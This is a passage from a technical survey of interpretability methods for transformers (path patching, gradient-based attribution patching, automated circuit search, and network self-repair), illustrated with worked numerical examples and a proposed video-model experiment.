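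If the receiver is an attention head, we can save its query, key or value separately in step 2. Suppose an early head writes the direction of a moving box into the box's token, and a later head attends to that token from the classification token. The early head can affect the later head's key, which helps determine how much attention the box's token gets, or its value, which determines what the later head copies. It can't affect the query by this route, because the query comes from the classification token.

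### Direct and indirect effects

In a hypothetical video classifier, head A adds 1 directly to the logit difference between "push left" and "push right", and another 3 through a later head B. Both contributions are zero in the corrupted run.

| What receives A's corrupted output | Direct part | Part through B | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
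| Final residual state only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Head B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Everything (activation patching) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Activation patching at A gives a total effect of 4, which path patching divides into 3 through B and 1 through other routes. Patching B's own output would also give 3, but it wouldn't show that B got the information from A.

The two route effects add up to the total effect here only because the model adds the routes' contributions. Suppose instead that A sends its signal to heads B and C, and an MLP layer adds 4 to the logit difference only if both pass it on. Corrupting either route alone in the clean run removes all 4, so the two route effects add up to 8. Restoring either route alone in the corrupted run adds nothing, so they add up to 0. Activation patching of A gives an effect of 4 in both directions.

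Corrupting the routes one after the other always gives the right total, but the split between them depends on the order. In this example, whichever route comes first accounts for all 4, and the other accounts for none. A claim that 75 per cent of a head's effect passes through one route must therefore include the state of the other routes.

### Testing a whole set of routes

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. The experimenter lists the routes they think matter and feeds the corrupted input into all the others. If the list is sufficient, the output should stay the same.

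To give each route its own input, they write the network out in full. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

The input appears four times, once for each route, so each appearance can have its own value:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

Corrupting only $x_1$ tests the direct effect of $f_0$, and corrupting only $x_3$ tests its effect through $f_1$. In causal mediation analysis, an effect along one route is called a path-specific effect, a concept from Judea Pearl's work.

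If $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $G_H$ the network with every unlisted route corrupted, the list's score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(G(x),\, G_H(x, x')\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(G(x),\, G(x')\big)}.$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to check a well-known account of how language models repeat phrases. If a text contains "Nathan" and later another "N", a model can predict "athan". In the simplest account, a first-layer head labels each token with the one before it, and a second-layer head, called an induction head, finds the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it.

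In a two-layer model without MLP layers, they tested how much of the behavior of two induction heads this account explains. A score of 0 means that the account does no better than corrupting everything that passes through those heads. The simplest account scored only 28.2 per cent, so it had identified real routes but missed most of what the heads did. Adding routes from nearby tokens raised the score to 55.2 per cent. One of the heads also seemed to increase the probability of any token that had already appeared, and including this effect brought the score to 73.5 per cent.

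An incomplete list can still get a high score. If five identical components decide an answer by majority vote, a list with three of them scores 100 per cent, even though the model uses all five.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The first well-known circuit found with path patching is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average logit difference is 3.56. To make the corrupted inputs, Wang and colleagues replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated names.

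The analysis worked backwards from the logits. Path patching from each head to the final residual state identified three heads that strongly support the right name and two that work against it. The three supporting heads are the name-copying heads described earlier, which copy the missing name.

Next, they made the queries of these copying heads the receiver and found four earlier heads that affect them. Corrupting this route made the copying heads pay more attention to "John", the repeated name, so the four heads normally steer attention away from it. They then traced the four heads' values back another step and found heads that detect the repetition.

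Further patching showed that the four heads steer the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name mostly by passing on its position, and less by passing on the name itself. Reversing the position information changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Reversing the name information lowered the difference only to 1.77.

The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their averages, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. They also predicted from the circuit that if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the longer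 text alone doesn't explain the errors.

But the circuit is incomplete. Removing all three copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 87 per cent of the original logit difference. They also left the MLP layers intact throughout, although the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route the names, but not what the MLP layers contribute.

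### Direct effects in a study of viewpoint rotation

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, applied path patching to language models and vision-language models given only text. A typical question describes someone who sees a plate, turns left 90 degrees, sees a faucet, then turns right 90 degrees. The model has to name what the person now sees, or answer "unknown" if the person hasn't faced that way before. Human volunteers answered every question correctly, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7 per cent.

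Each corrupted prompt reverses the direction of the last turn in the original. Reversing a turn of 0, 180 or 360 degrees doesn't change which way the person ends up facing, so keeping only pairs with different correct answers limits the results to questions that end with a turn of 90 or 270 degrees. The route from each head to the logits was then patched.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only a few heads had a clear effect, mainly in layers 21 to 28 of 28. Removing the highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones. A probe read the direction the person faces increasingly well up to about layer 20, and less well after that. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first computes this direction and then chooses an answer.

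The absence of effects in early layers is weak evidence for this, because they tested only direct routes to the logits. An early head that computes the orientation would probably act through later heads, which the method freezes. Finding it would require making the important late heads the receivers, as Wang and colleagues did.

The same problem affects their explanation of the model's errors. They argue that the late heads fail to connect the orientation with the object seen in that direction, but they didn't patch the routes that bring this information to those heads. Training only the 32 highest-ranked heads raised accuracy from 48.7 to 78.7 per cent. This shows that changing those heads can help, but accuracy could have risen even if the original errors began elsewhere.

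The averaging may also distort the ranking. Each head's effect was computed as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, separately for each pair, and then averaged. Since the model answers more than half of the questions wrongly, some gaps may be close to zero, and a few such pairs could dominate the average. Dividing the average change by the average gap would avoid this.

### Changing what a head reads

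*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces information through several groups of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model receives a still image with four panels, each showing a letter inside a shape, and a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model produces the letter right after the colon.

States from a source run were copied into a target run with a different image and question. The shapes are in a different order in the two images and all the letters differ, so the answer after a patch shows what kind of information the patch moved. For example, if the patch moved the location of the requested panel, the model should name the letter at that location in the target image.

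They first patched heads at the word for the shape, changing the queries, the keys of the image tokens and the values separately.

| What the patch changes | Expected answer, from the target image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | Letter inside the shape named in the source question | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | Letter where the source image shows the target's requested shape | 83.1% |
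| Both | Letter at the location of the source's answer | 95.0% |
| Image values read by 16 heads | The original answer, unchanged | 95.4% |

The queries therefore carry the requested shape, and the keys carry the layout of the image. The heads combine the two to locate the right panel, but they don't yet read its letter.

Changing the keys for one head takes some care in this model because four heads share each set of keys and values. Gandikota and colleagues recomputed the attention scores of the chosen head alone, so the other three were unaffected. To change values, they kept the head's attention weights and replaced its result $s_i$ with

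$$s_i + \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}\,\big(v_j^{\text{new}} - v_j\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of positions from which the head should receive different information.

Gandikota and colleagues call their method activation patching, but one of their experiments isolates a route between two groups of heads. Sixteen "binding" heads find the panel's location at the shape word, and 16 "relay" heads bring it to the colon. The researchers patched the binding heads in one run, then took an unedited run and let only the relay heads read the changed values at the shape word. The answer moved to the source's location in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they kept the patch but gave the relay heads the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases.

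This is strong evidence that the location reaches the colon through the relay heads. It doesn't show that the binding heads affect the relay heads directly, because other components at the shape word could respond to the patch before the relay heads read it. Freezing those components would test the direct connection.

A third group of 32 "gaze" heads uses the location to read the letter. Holding their queries at the original values cancelled the effect of the binding patch in 98.4 per cent of cases. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the image, the model still answered 88.2 per cent of questions correctly, because other tokens could supply the letter. When they also blocked that route, accuracy fell to 2.6 per cent.

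They also studied questions with several answers, for which the model has to keep track of what it has already listed. In one test, they took a source run that had already named the letters in panels 2 and 4, and copied the state at its last comma into a target run that had named nothing. With a patch at layer 20, the target run continued with the first match after panel 4 in 98.4 per cent of cases. It should have skipped its first two matches if the state recorded only that two letters were done. At that layer, the state evidently records how far along the row the model has got.

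With 1,152 heads to choose from, some will look important by chance. Gandikota and colleagues ranked the heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 to choose how many to keep, and reported results on 500 pairs not used in either step. They also compared each group with random heads from the same layers, so a lucky selection is unlikely to explain the results. But all 800 pairs in these tests came from the same image generator, so testing on separate pairs doesn't show whether the heads work the same way on other kinds of images.

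### A design for video

A search of arXiv on 4 December 2026, limited to papers since June 2025, returned eight excerpts. None described path patching of a video transformer, but the search was too small to rule out that such a study exists.

A natural first experiment would test whether early heads that compare frames feed a later MLP layer, as Chereddy's account of ViViT requires.

The model must allow attention between frames where the experimenter looks for senders. The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B wouldn't work because its mask prevents attention between time slices. Sethuraman and colleagues calculated what the attention scores between slices would be without the mask and found that queries and keys in the last layer are compatible across slices, so someone who looked only at queries and keys might pick heads that can never compare frames. A ViViT-B with joint attention, trained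 to tell leftward from rightward movement, would be suitable.

A simulator could generate a pair of clips in which a box slides to the centre, from the right in the clean clip and from the left in the corrupted one. The box rests at the centre during the last two time slices of both clips, so any difference at the tokens for those slices must have come from earlier slices, as with the shared endings in *TwinPast*.

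Both sender and receiver should be at the tokens that cover the resting box. An MLP layer processes each token separately, so with all other heads frozen, a change at one token can't reach an MLP layer's input at another. Before testing any routes, the experimenter should patch the residual stream at these tokens to check that they affect the answer.

The candidate senders are the 48 heads in the first four blocks. To find heads that combine frames in video-language models, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each head attends to the video and how many time slices its attention spreads over. The second measure could miss a head that compares the current slice with just one earlier slice, so the share of attention that goes to earlier slices would be a better guide for this experiment. The patch should use the formula above to change only the values the head reads from those earlier slices,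 so that it tests information from earlier frames.

**Receiver.** The receivers are the MLP layers of blocks 5 to 11. The one in block 12 can't affect the classifier from these positions. Let $y_i$ be the clean residual stream at token $i$ just before the chosen MLP layer, and $\Delta_i$ the change in the sender's output after its output matrix. If all other heads and the MLP layers in between stay frozen, the MLP layer's new output is

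$$\tilde m_i = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(y_i + \Delta_i)\big).$$

The experimenter inserts $\tilde m_i$ into the clean run, leaves $y_i$ unchanged, and lets the later blocks compute normally. Step 2 of the algorithm then needs no separate run, because adding $\Delta_i$ gives the receiver's input exactly. With 48 senders and 7 receivers, there are 336 routes, or 67,200 patched runs for 200 pairs. The number of runs would grow quickly with longer routes.

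The outcome is the drop in the logit difference between "left" and "right", as a share of the gap in that difference between the clean and corrupted clips. Running the same test in the denoising direction would help detect AND and OR interactions. The controls are random heads from the same blocks and clip pairs in which two different boxes move in the same direction. The experimenter should choose the heads on one set of clips and report results on another set with new boxes and backgrounds.

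If a head has a large total effect and much of it remains when only one MLP layer receives the change, that MLP layer uses what the head brings from earlier frames. If the effect through each MLP layer is small, the next step is to change the inputs of all seven together, since the others may compensate when only one is changed. If that also has little effect, the head probably acts through later attention heads or through MLP layers that the test left out. A clear positive result would still not show what the MLP layer computes. It might combine the box's earlier and current positions into a direction, or only amplify a direction the head had already written.

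## Gradient approximations and automated circuit search

The experiment proposed above takes 67,200 runs to cover 336 routes, about 1 per cent of the connections between components in a model the size of ViViT-B. To cover more, researchers estimate the effects of patches from gradients or use a program to select which connections to keep.

### Counting the connections

Take a transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer, and give every head separate query, key and value inputs. Layer $\ell$ can receive the input embedding and the outputs of 13 components from each earlier layer, which makes $13\ell - 12$ senders. Each sender connects to 36 head inputs in that layer. The MLP layer also receives the 12 heads beside it, so it has $13\ell$ senders, and the logits receive all 157 outputs. The total is

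$$\underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} 36\,(13\ell-12)}_{\text{heads: }31{,}320} + \underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} 13\ell}_{\text{MLP layers: }1{,}014} + \underbrace{157}_{\text{logits}} = 32{,}491.$$

Each of these connections covers all token positions. Splitting them by position in ViViT-B multiplies their number by 3,137, to about 102 million. Attention also links positions inside each head, which adds the 1.4 billion token-to-token connections mentioned earlier ($3{,}137^2 \times 144$).

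Exact patching takes one run per connection for each pair of clips. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this scales poorly even for GPT-2 small, which has the same 12 layers of 12 heads. Testing all 32,491 connections between components on 200 pairs of clips would take about 6.5 million runs.

### One gradient for every site

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. Let $M(s)$ be the output measure in the corrupted run as a function of one internal state $s$. For a small change, $M$ is close to a straight line:

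$$M(s_{\text{clean}}) \approx M(s_{\text{corrupted}}) + (s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}})^{\top}\, \nabla_s M \big|_{s = s_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The last term is the estimated effect. It is the difference between the clean and corrupted states multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the measure changes with each number in the state. Dividing this term by the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs gives an estimated restoration score.

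The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of clips. The forward passes are the clean and corrupted runs, which give the difference in activations at every site. The backward pass applies the chain rule from $M$ through the corrupted run to the input, computing the gradient at every state along the way. The estimate for each site is then the dot product of its difference and its gradient. These three passes replace the 37,646 runs that an exact sweep of ViViT-B's residual states needs.

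Edge attribution patching applies the same approximation to connections between components. It multiplies the difference in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, so the estimate leaves out the sender's effects through other routes.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of denoising with a gradient from the corrupted run, and the effect of noising with a gradient from the clean run. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies attribution patching to image tokens in a vision-language model and takes the gradient from one of these runs. A second backward pass, on the other run, would give the other estimate.

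### When the straight line fails

Suppose a component computes the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and a patch moves its input from −6 to +6. The output rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a change of 0.995. But the slope at −6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient approximation estimates a change of 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03.

Attention can produce the same error. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out that when a patch changes a single key, the attention weight on that token follows a sigmoid as its attention score changes. The problem gets worse with more tokens. If a ViViT-B head spreads its attention evenly, each token gets a weight of 1/3,137. Raising one token's attention score by 10 increases its weight to 0.88, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.003. With 15 tokens, the true rise would be 0.93 and the estimate 0.62.

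AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In language models with up to 12 billion parameters, AtP\* greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that the estimates missed.

AtP\* also handles direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 5 to the measure directly and removes 4.5 through later layers, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is about zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect removes the cancellation.

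Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values. In the sigmoid example, five evenly spaced points (−4.8, −2.4, 0, 2.4 and 4.8) give an estimate of 1.005, close to the true value of 0.995.

Moving each component separately along its own path would take many passes per component. The usual version for connections, EAP-IG, instead moves the whole input from corrupted to clean, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, so each pass covers all components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses EAP-IG because it performed best in a 2025 benchmark. ViViT's tokens are a linear function of the pixels, so the halfway input is an equal blend of the two clips. If a box moves left in one clip and right in the other, the blend shows two half-transparent boxes, and the estimate depends partly on how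 the model handles such footage.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact patching in language models. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and not from the nonlinearity at the patched component itself. To correct it, they add a second-order term:

$$\hat\Delta = \delta^{\top} \nabla_s M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta,$$

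where $\delta$ is the change in the state and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. The correction takes another backward pass for each component. In the sigmoid example, it raises the estimate from 0.03 to only 0.21, because the change is too large. A multi-step version divides the change into smaller steps and corrects each one.

The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one with Mary and John.

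| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |

Errors of this size can hide important heads. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

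The errors of about 40 per cent for facts are puzzling because Zhang and Wang integrated each head's gradient along its own path, which should give the exact effect with enough points. Either the effect changes abruptly along the path, or the estimates and the exact patches measure slightly different things.

They also propose a reliability score to identify which estimates need correcting. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. Computing it therefore already gives the one-step correction, so flagging components saves work only if the flagged components are then corrected with the multi-step version. All these tests changed a single token in a sentence, whereas reversing a box's movement changes many tokens in a clip.

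Gradients are also noisy in image transformers, which makes them harder to use. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, used gradients to select neurons in an image classifier and measured how much of the model's output those neurons preserved. The score was 26.3 per cent, barely above 24.9 per cent for random neurons. Correcting the gradients by removing and rescaling some backward paths raised the score to 61.4 per cent. With learned features in place of neurons, the same correction raised it from 74.2 to 94.1 per cent. Kim, Kim and colleagues averaged the features over all tokens to keep the circuits small. In video, this averaging would discard where and when something happens.

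### Memory for long clips

Gradient methods need more memory than ordinary patching because the backward pass reuses intermediate values from the forward pass. In ViViT-B, the attention weights alone contain 1.4 billion values, 49 times as many as the residual states after all 12 blocks combined, and take 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. AtP\* uses the original attention weights, the patched attention weights and their gradients. Storing all three at once takes about 8.5 gigabytes, while processing one head at a time reduces this to about 60 megabytes. Doubling the number of frames roughly quadruples these memory requirements.

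### Letting a program remove connections

Attribution patching ranks connections but doesn't choose a circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this choice with a method called ACDC, which they describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output:

1. Take one connection into the current component and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted run.
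2. Measure how far the output moves from that of the full model.
3. If the distance grows by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every connection, then move on to earlier components.

With $H$ for the current circuit and $H'$ for the circuit without the connection, the program removes the connection if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

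where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. Each test resembles path patching on one connection, but everything removed earlier stays corrupted.

In GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections for a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted inputs and output measure.

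The result can also depend on the order of the tests. If two connections carry the same signal and either is enough, the program removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. The threshold limits only the damage from each removal, and thousands of small losses can add up, so the finished circuit needs to be tested as a whole.

### Circuits in image transformers

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted this search to image transformers in a method called Vi-CD. They applied it to ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 layers of 12 heads, and to OpenCLIP, which matches images to text. For the corrupted input, they replaced the object with plausible background, so connections that carry only background information have little effect.

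They gave all heads in a block one shared input. By the count above, this leaves 2,041 connections (870 + 1,014 + 157). Testing each connection once on the 128 images they used per class takes about 261,000 runs. The program kept a connection if corrupting it changed the logit of the correct class by more than a threshold.

In ViT-B, Vi-CD found circuits that classified images of their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections, or about 200. Circuits from EAP-IG needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and those from plain edge attribution patching did little better than random ones. Vi-CD measures each effect exactly and accounts for the connections it has already removed. The other two methods save computation by using gradients to rank all connections once, and the comparison shows how much accuracy this loses in image transformers.

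The faithfulness test is lenient because it uses only images of the target class. A circuit that labelled every image "zebra" would score 100 per cent on zebras. In a harder test, Żukowska and colleagues combined the circuits for two classes and found that the combined circuit could distinguish images of the two classes.

They also searched for the circuit behind an attack in which a word printed on a picture makes OpenCLIP name that word instead of the object. Weakening the corresponding signal in the circuit's components lowered the attack's success rate from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent for large text. They had chosen the strength of the intervention to reduce success by 90 per cent, so the small drop in accuracy on clean images, from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent, is more informative. Random connections gave a worse trade-off between stopping the attack and preserving accuracy. But the intervention changed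 each component's whole output, so it tests the choice of components more than the connections between them.

Żukowska and colleagues argue that connections show how information travels, whereas earlier neuron-based circuits show only which units matter. They did not compare the two approaches empirically. Repeated searches for the same class produced circuits that only partly overlapped.

### Estimates and exact patches in robot models

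In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) checked attribution patching in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They corrupted only the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right" or deleting the text. They patched the residual stream after the attention step in each layer of the part that generates the movement. They took the gradient from the corrupted run and used the error in the predicted movement as the output measure.

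For GR00T N1.7, the estimates closely followed exact patching in the layers checked, with a correlation of 0.946 (0.972 for the rankings). For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 (0.097 for the rankings), so the estimates were almost useless. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation to only 0.251.

In several layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of a reversed direction was close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching gave a strongly negative effect. Based on the estimates, Wulff and Cangelosi report that reversed directions have the largest effects in the early layers of both models, but exact patching doesn't support the sign or size of the estimates for π0.5. The models differ in too many ways for the experiment to show why the method works for only one of them, and the experiment did not test changes to the images.

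### What to validate in a video model

Patching each of ViViT-B's 144 heads exactly takes only 146 runs per pair, so there is little reason to estimate those effects. Estimates become useful for connections, or for heads at single positions, because there are 451,728 combinations of head and position.

Before relying on gradient estimates, an experimenter should patch a sample of sites exactly, in both directions and at several depths, and compare the estimated and exact effects by sign, size and ranking. The sample should include random sites as well as the highest-ranked ones, because checking only the highest-ranked sites can't reveal important ones that the estimates missed. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining sites to bound how large a missed effect could be.

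Inserting a quarter, half and then all of the difference between the clean and corrupted states would show whether the effect grows linearly. This check matters most for early layers and for changes that cover a whole moving object.

Group effects need a separate check, because the first-order estimate for several tokens in one layer is the sum of their individual estimates. In the earlier example, a box covers 30 tokens and the model needs clean states in any ten of them. Each token's estimate would be zero, and so would their sum, although patching all 30 restores the answer. Exact patches of whole objects and time slices would reveal the group effect.

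The clips used to test a circuit should be different from those used to find it, and should include examples of both answers. A circuit meant to detect leftward movement should output "left" for a box moving left and "right" for the matched clip of the box moving right, while connections outside the circuit take their values from a third clip that favours neither answer.

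## How patching results can mislead, and the checks that catch it

Exact patching avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but its results can still lead to wrong conclusions. The network may compensate for a removed component, or the patch may create a state that no input would produce. Even when neither happens, several mechanisms may fit the same measurements.

### When later components make up the loss

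Suppose an attention head adds 3 directly to the logit for "push left". When an experimenter removes it, later components add 2 more than before, so the logit falls by only 1. Someone who ranked heads by this drop would underestimate the head's direct contribution by two thirds. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

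$$\text{repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct} = -1 - (-3) = 2.$$

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether later layers compensate when an earlier layer's output is replaced. Using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output from other prompts. They then compared the drop in the logit of the model's top answer with the layer's direct contribution to that logit. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though replacing a layer's output removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When they replaced attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

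The compensation took two forms. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

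Rushing and Nanda found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from several families of language models. For many late heads, later components made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens there was hardly any repair, and on others the logit rose after the removal.

Some of the repair needs no other component to react at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a scale proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the scale before the removal and $S'$ the scale after it, then

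$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

If a logit is 15, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation restores more than half of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as rough. The same arithmetic applies to any video classifier that normalises its final token.

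Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation usually still reveals an important head despite partial repair, because even 30 per cent of the head's original effect can be relatively large. But a head just above the cutoff may fall below it, and complete repair would hide a head altogether.

Reporting both the direct effect from path patching (3) and the total effect from ordinary patching (1) reveals the compensation. Rushing and Nanda also recommend keeping the normalisation scale at its original value and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length the most.

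### A backup or a standing counterweight

Two mechanisms can produce the same measured effect of 1. A later component may be inactive until the head is removed, or it may counteract the head while the head is present and stop when it is removed.

| Case | Head adds | Later component adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, head present | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counterweight, head present | 3 | −2 | 1 |
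| Counterweight, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from counterweights. In each of the four language models they studied, which judge statements true or false, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually changed these neurons from their value on a statement to their value on its opposite. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change.

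Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in proportion: 52 acted as counterweights, opposing the neurons, and 16 passed their signal on. But Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the units for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded in proportion, and all seven were counterweights.

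To find backups, one can measure each candidate twice, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose. They remove a candidate head $u$ from the intact model, then remove it again from a model that has already lost a chosen set $S$ of important heads. The score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ present}).$$

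In the table above, the growth is 2 − 0 = 2 for the backup and 0 − 2 = −2 for the counterweight, so the score separates them.

Gong and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, where removing only the three name-copying heads did little damage. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best gradient-based ranking from the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads instead, matched for depth and damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. The growth therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

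Removing three heads from ViViT-B leaves 141 candidates, so the test would take 284 runs per clip. V-JEPA's local heads matter more as a group than their individual rankings suggest, and the test could also show whether they back one another up.

### States the network never produces

Patching part of an internal state combines numbers from two runs, and there may be no input that produces the combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) illustrates this with states that lie within a fixed distance of their class average. Suppose the average is (0, 0) and the limit is 1. The states (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both within the limit, but patching the second number of the second state into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the average. The paper proves that, for most shapes the natural states can form, enough patches of this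 kind will produce a state outside the shape.

Such a state does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a partial patch can also produce a convincing false result. They consider patches that change a state $h$ only along one direction $v$, a vector of length 1, to match a state $h'$ from another run:

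$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v.$$

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

Patching a run with $x = 1$ from a run with $x = 3$, along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output from 1 to 3. The network behaves as if its input were 3, although the patch did not change the third number, which carries the signal. The patch used the difference in the first number to activate the second, which is otherwise dormant.

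Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction inside one MLP layer so that patching along it would shift the model's output towards the wrong name. This patch lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but patching the layer's entire hidden state raised it by 8 per cent.

The layer's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect shrank from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. Most of the original effect therefore came from differences that normally don't affect the layer's output. ViViT-B's MLP layers are the same size, so patching them could mislead in the same way.

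A direction in the residual stream passed this check. Its effect was 140.7 per cent before the same kind of removal and 127.5 per cent after it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even this direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state (123.6 per cent). An effect larger than that of the whole state is therefore a reason to investigate a direction, but not enough to reject it.

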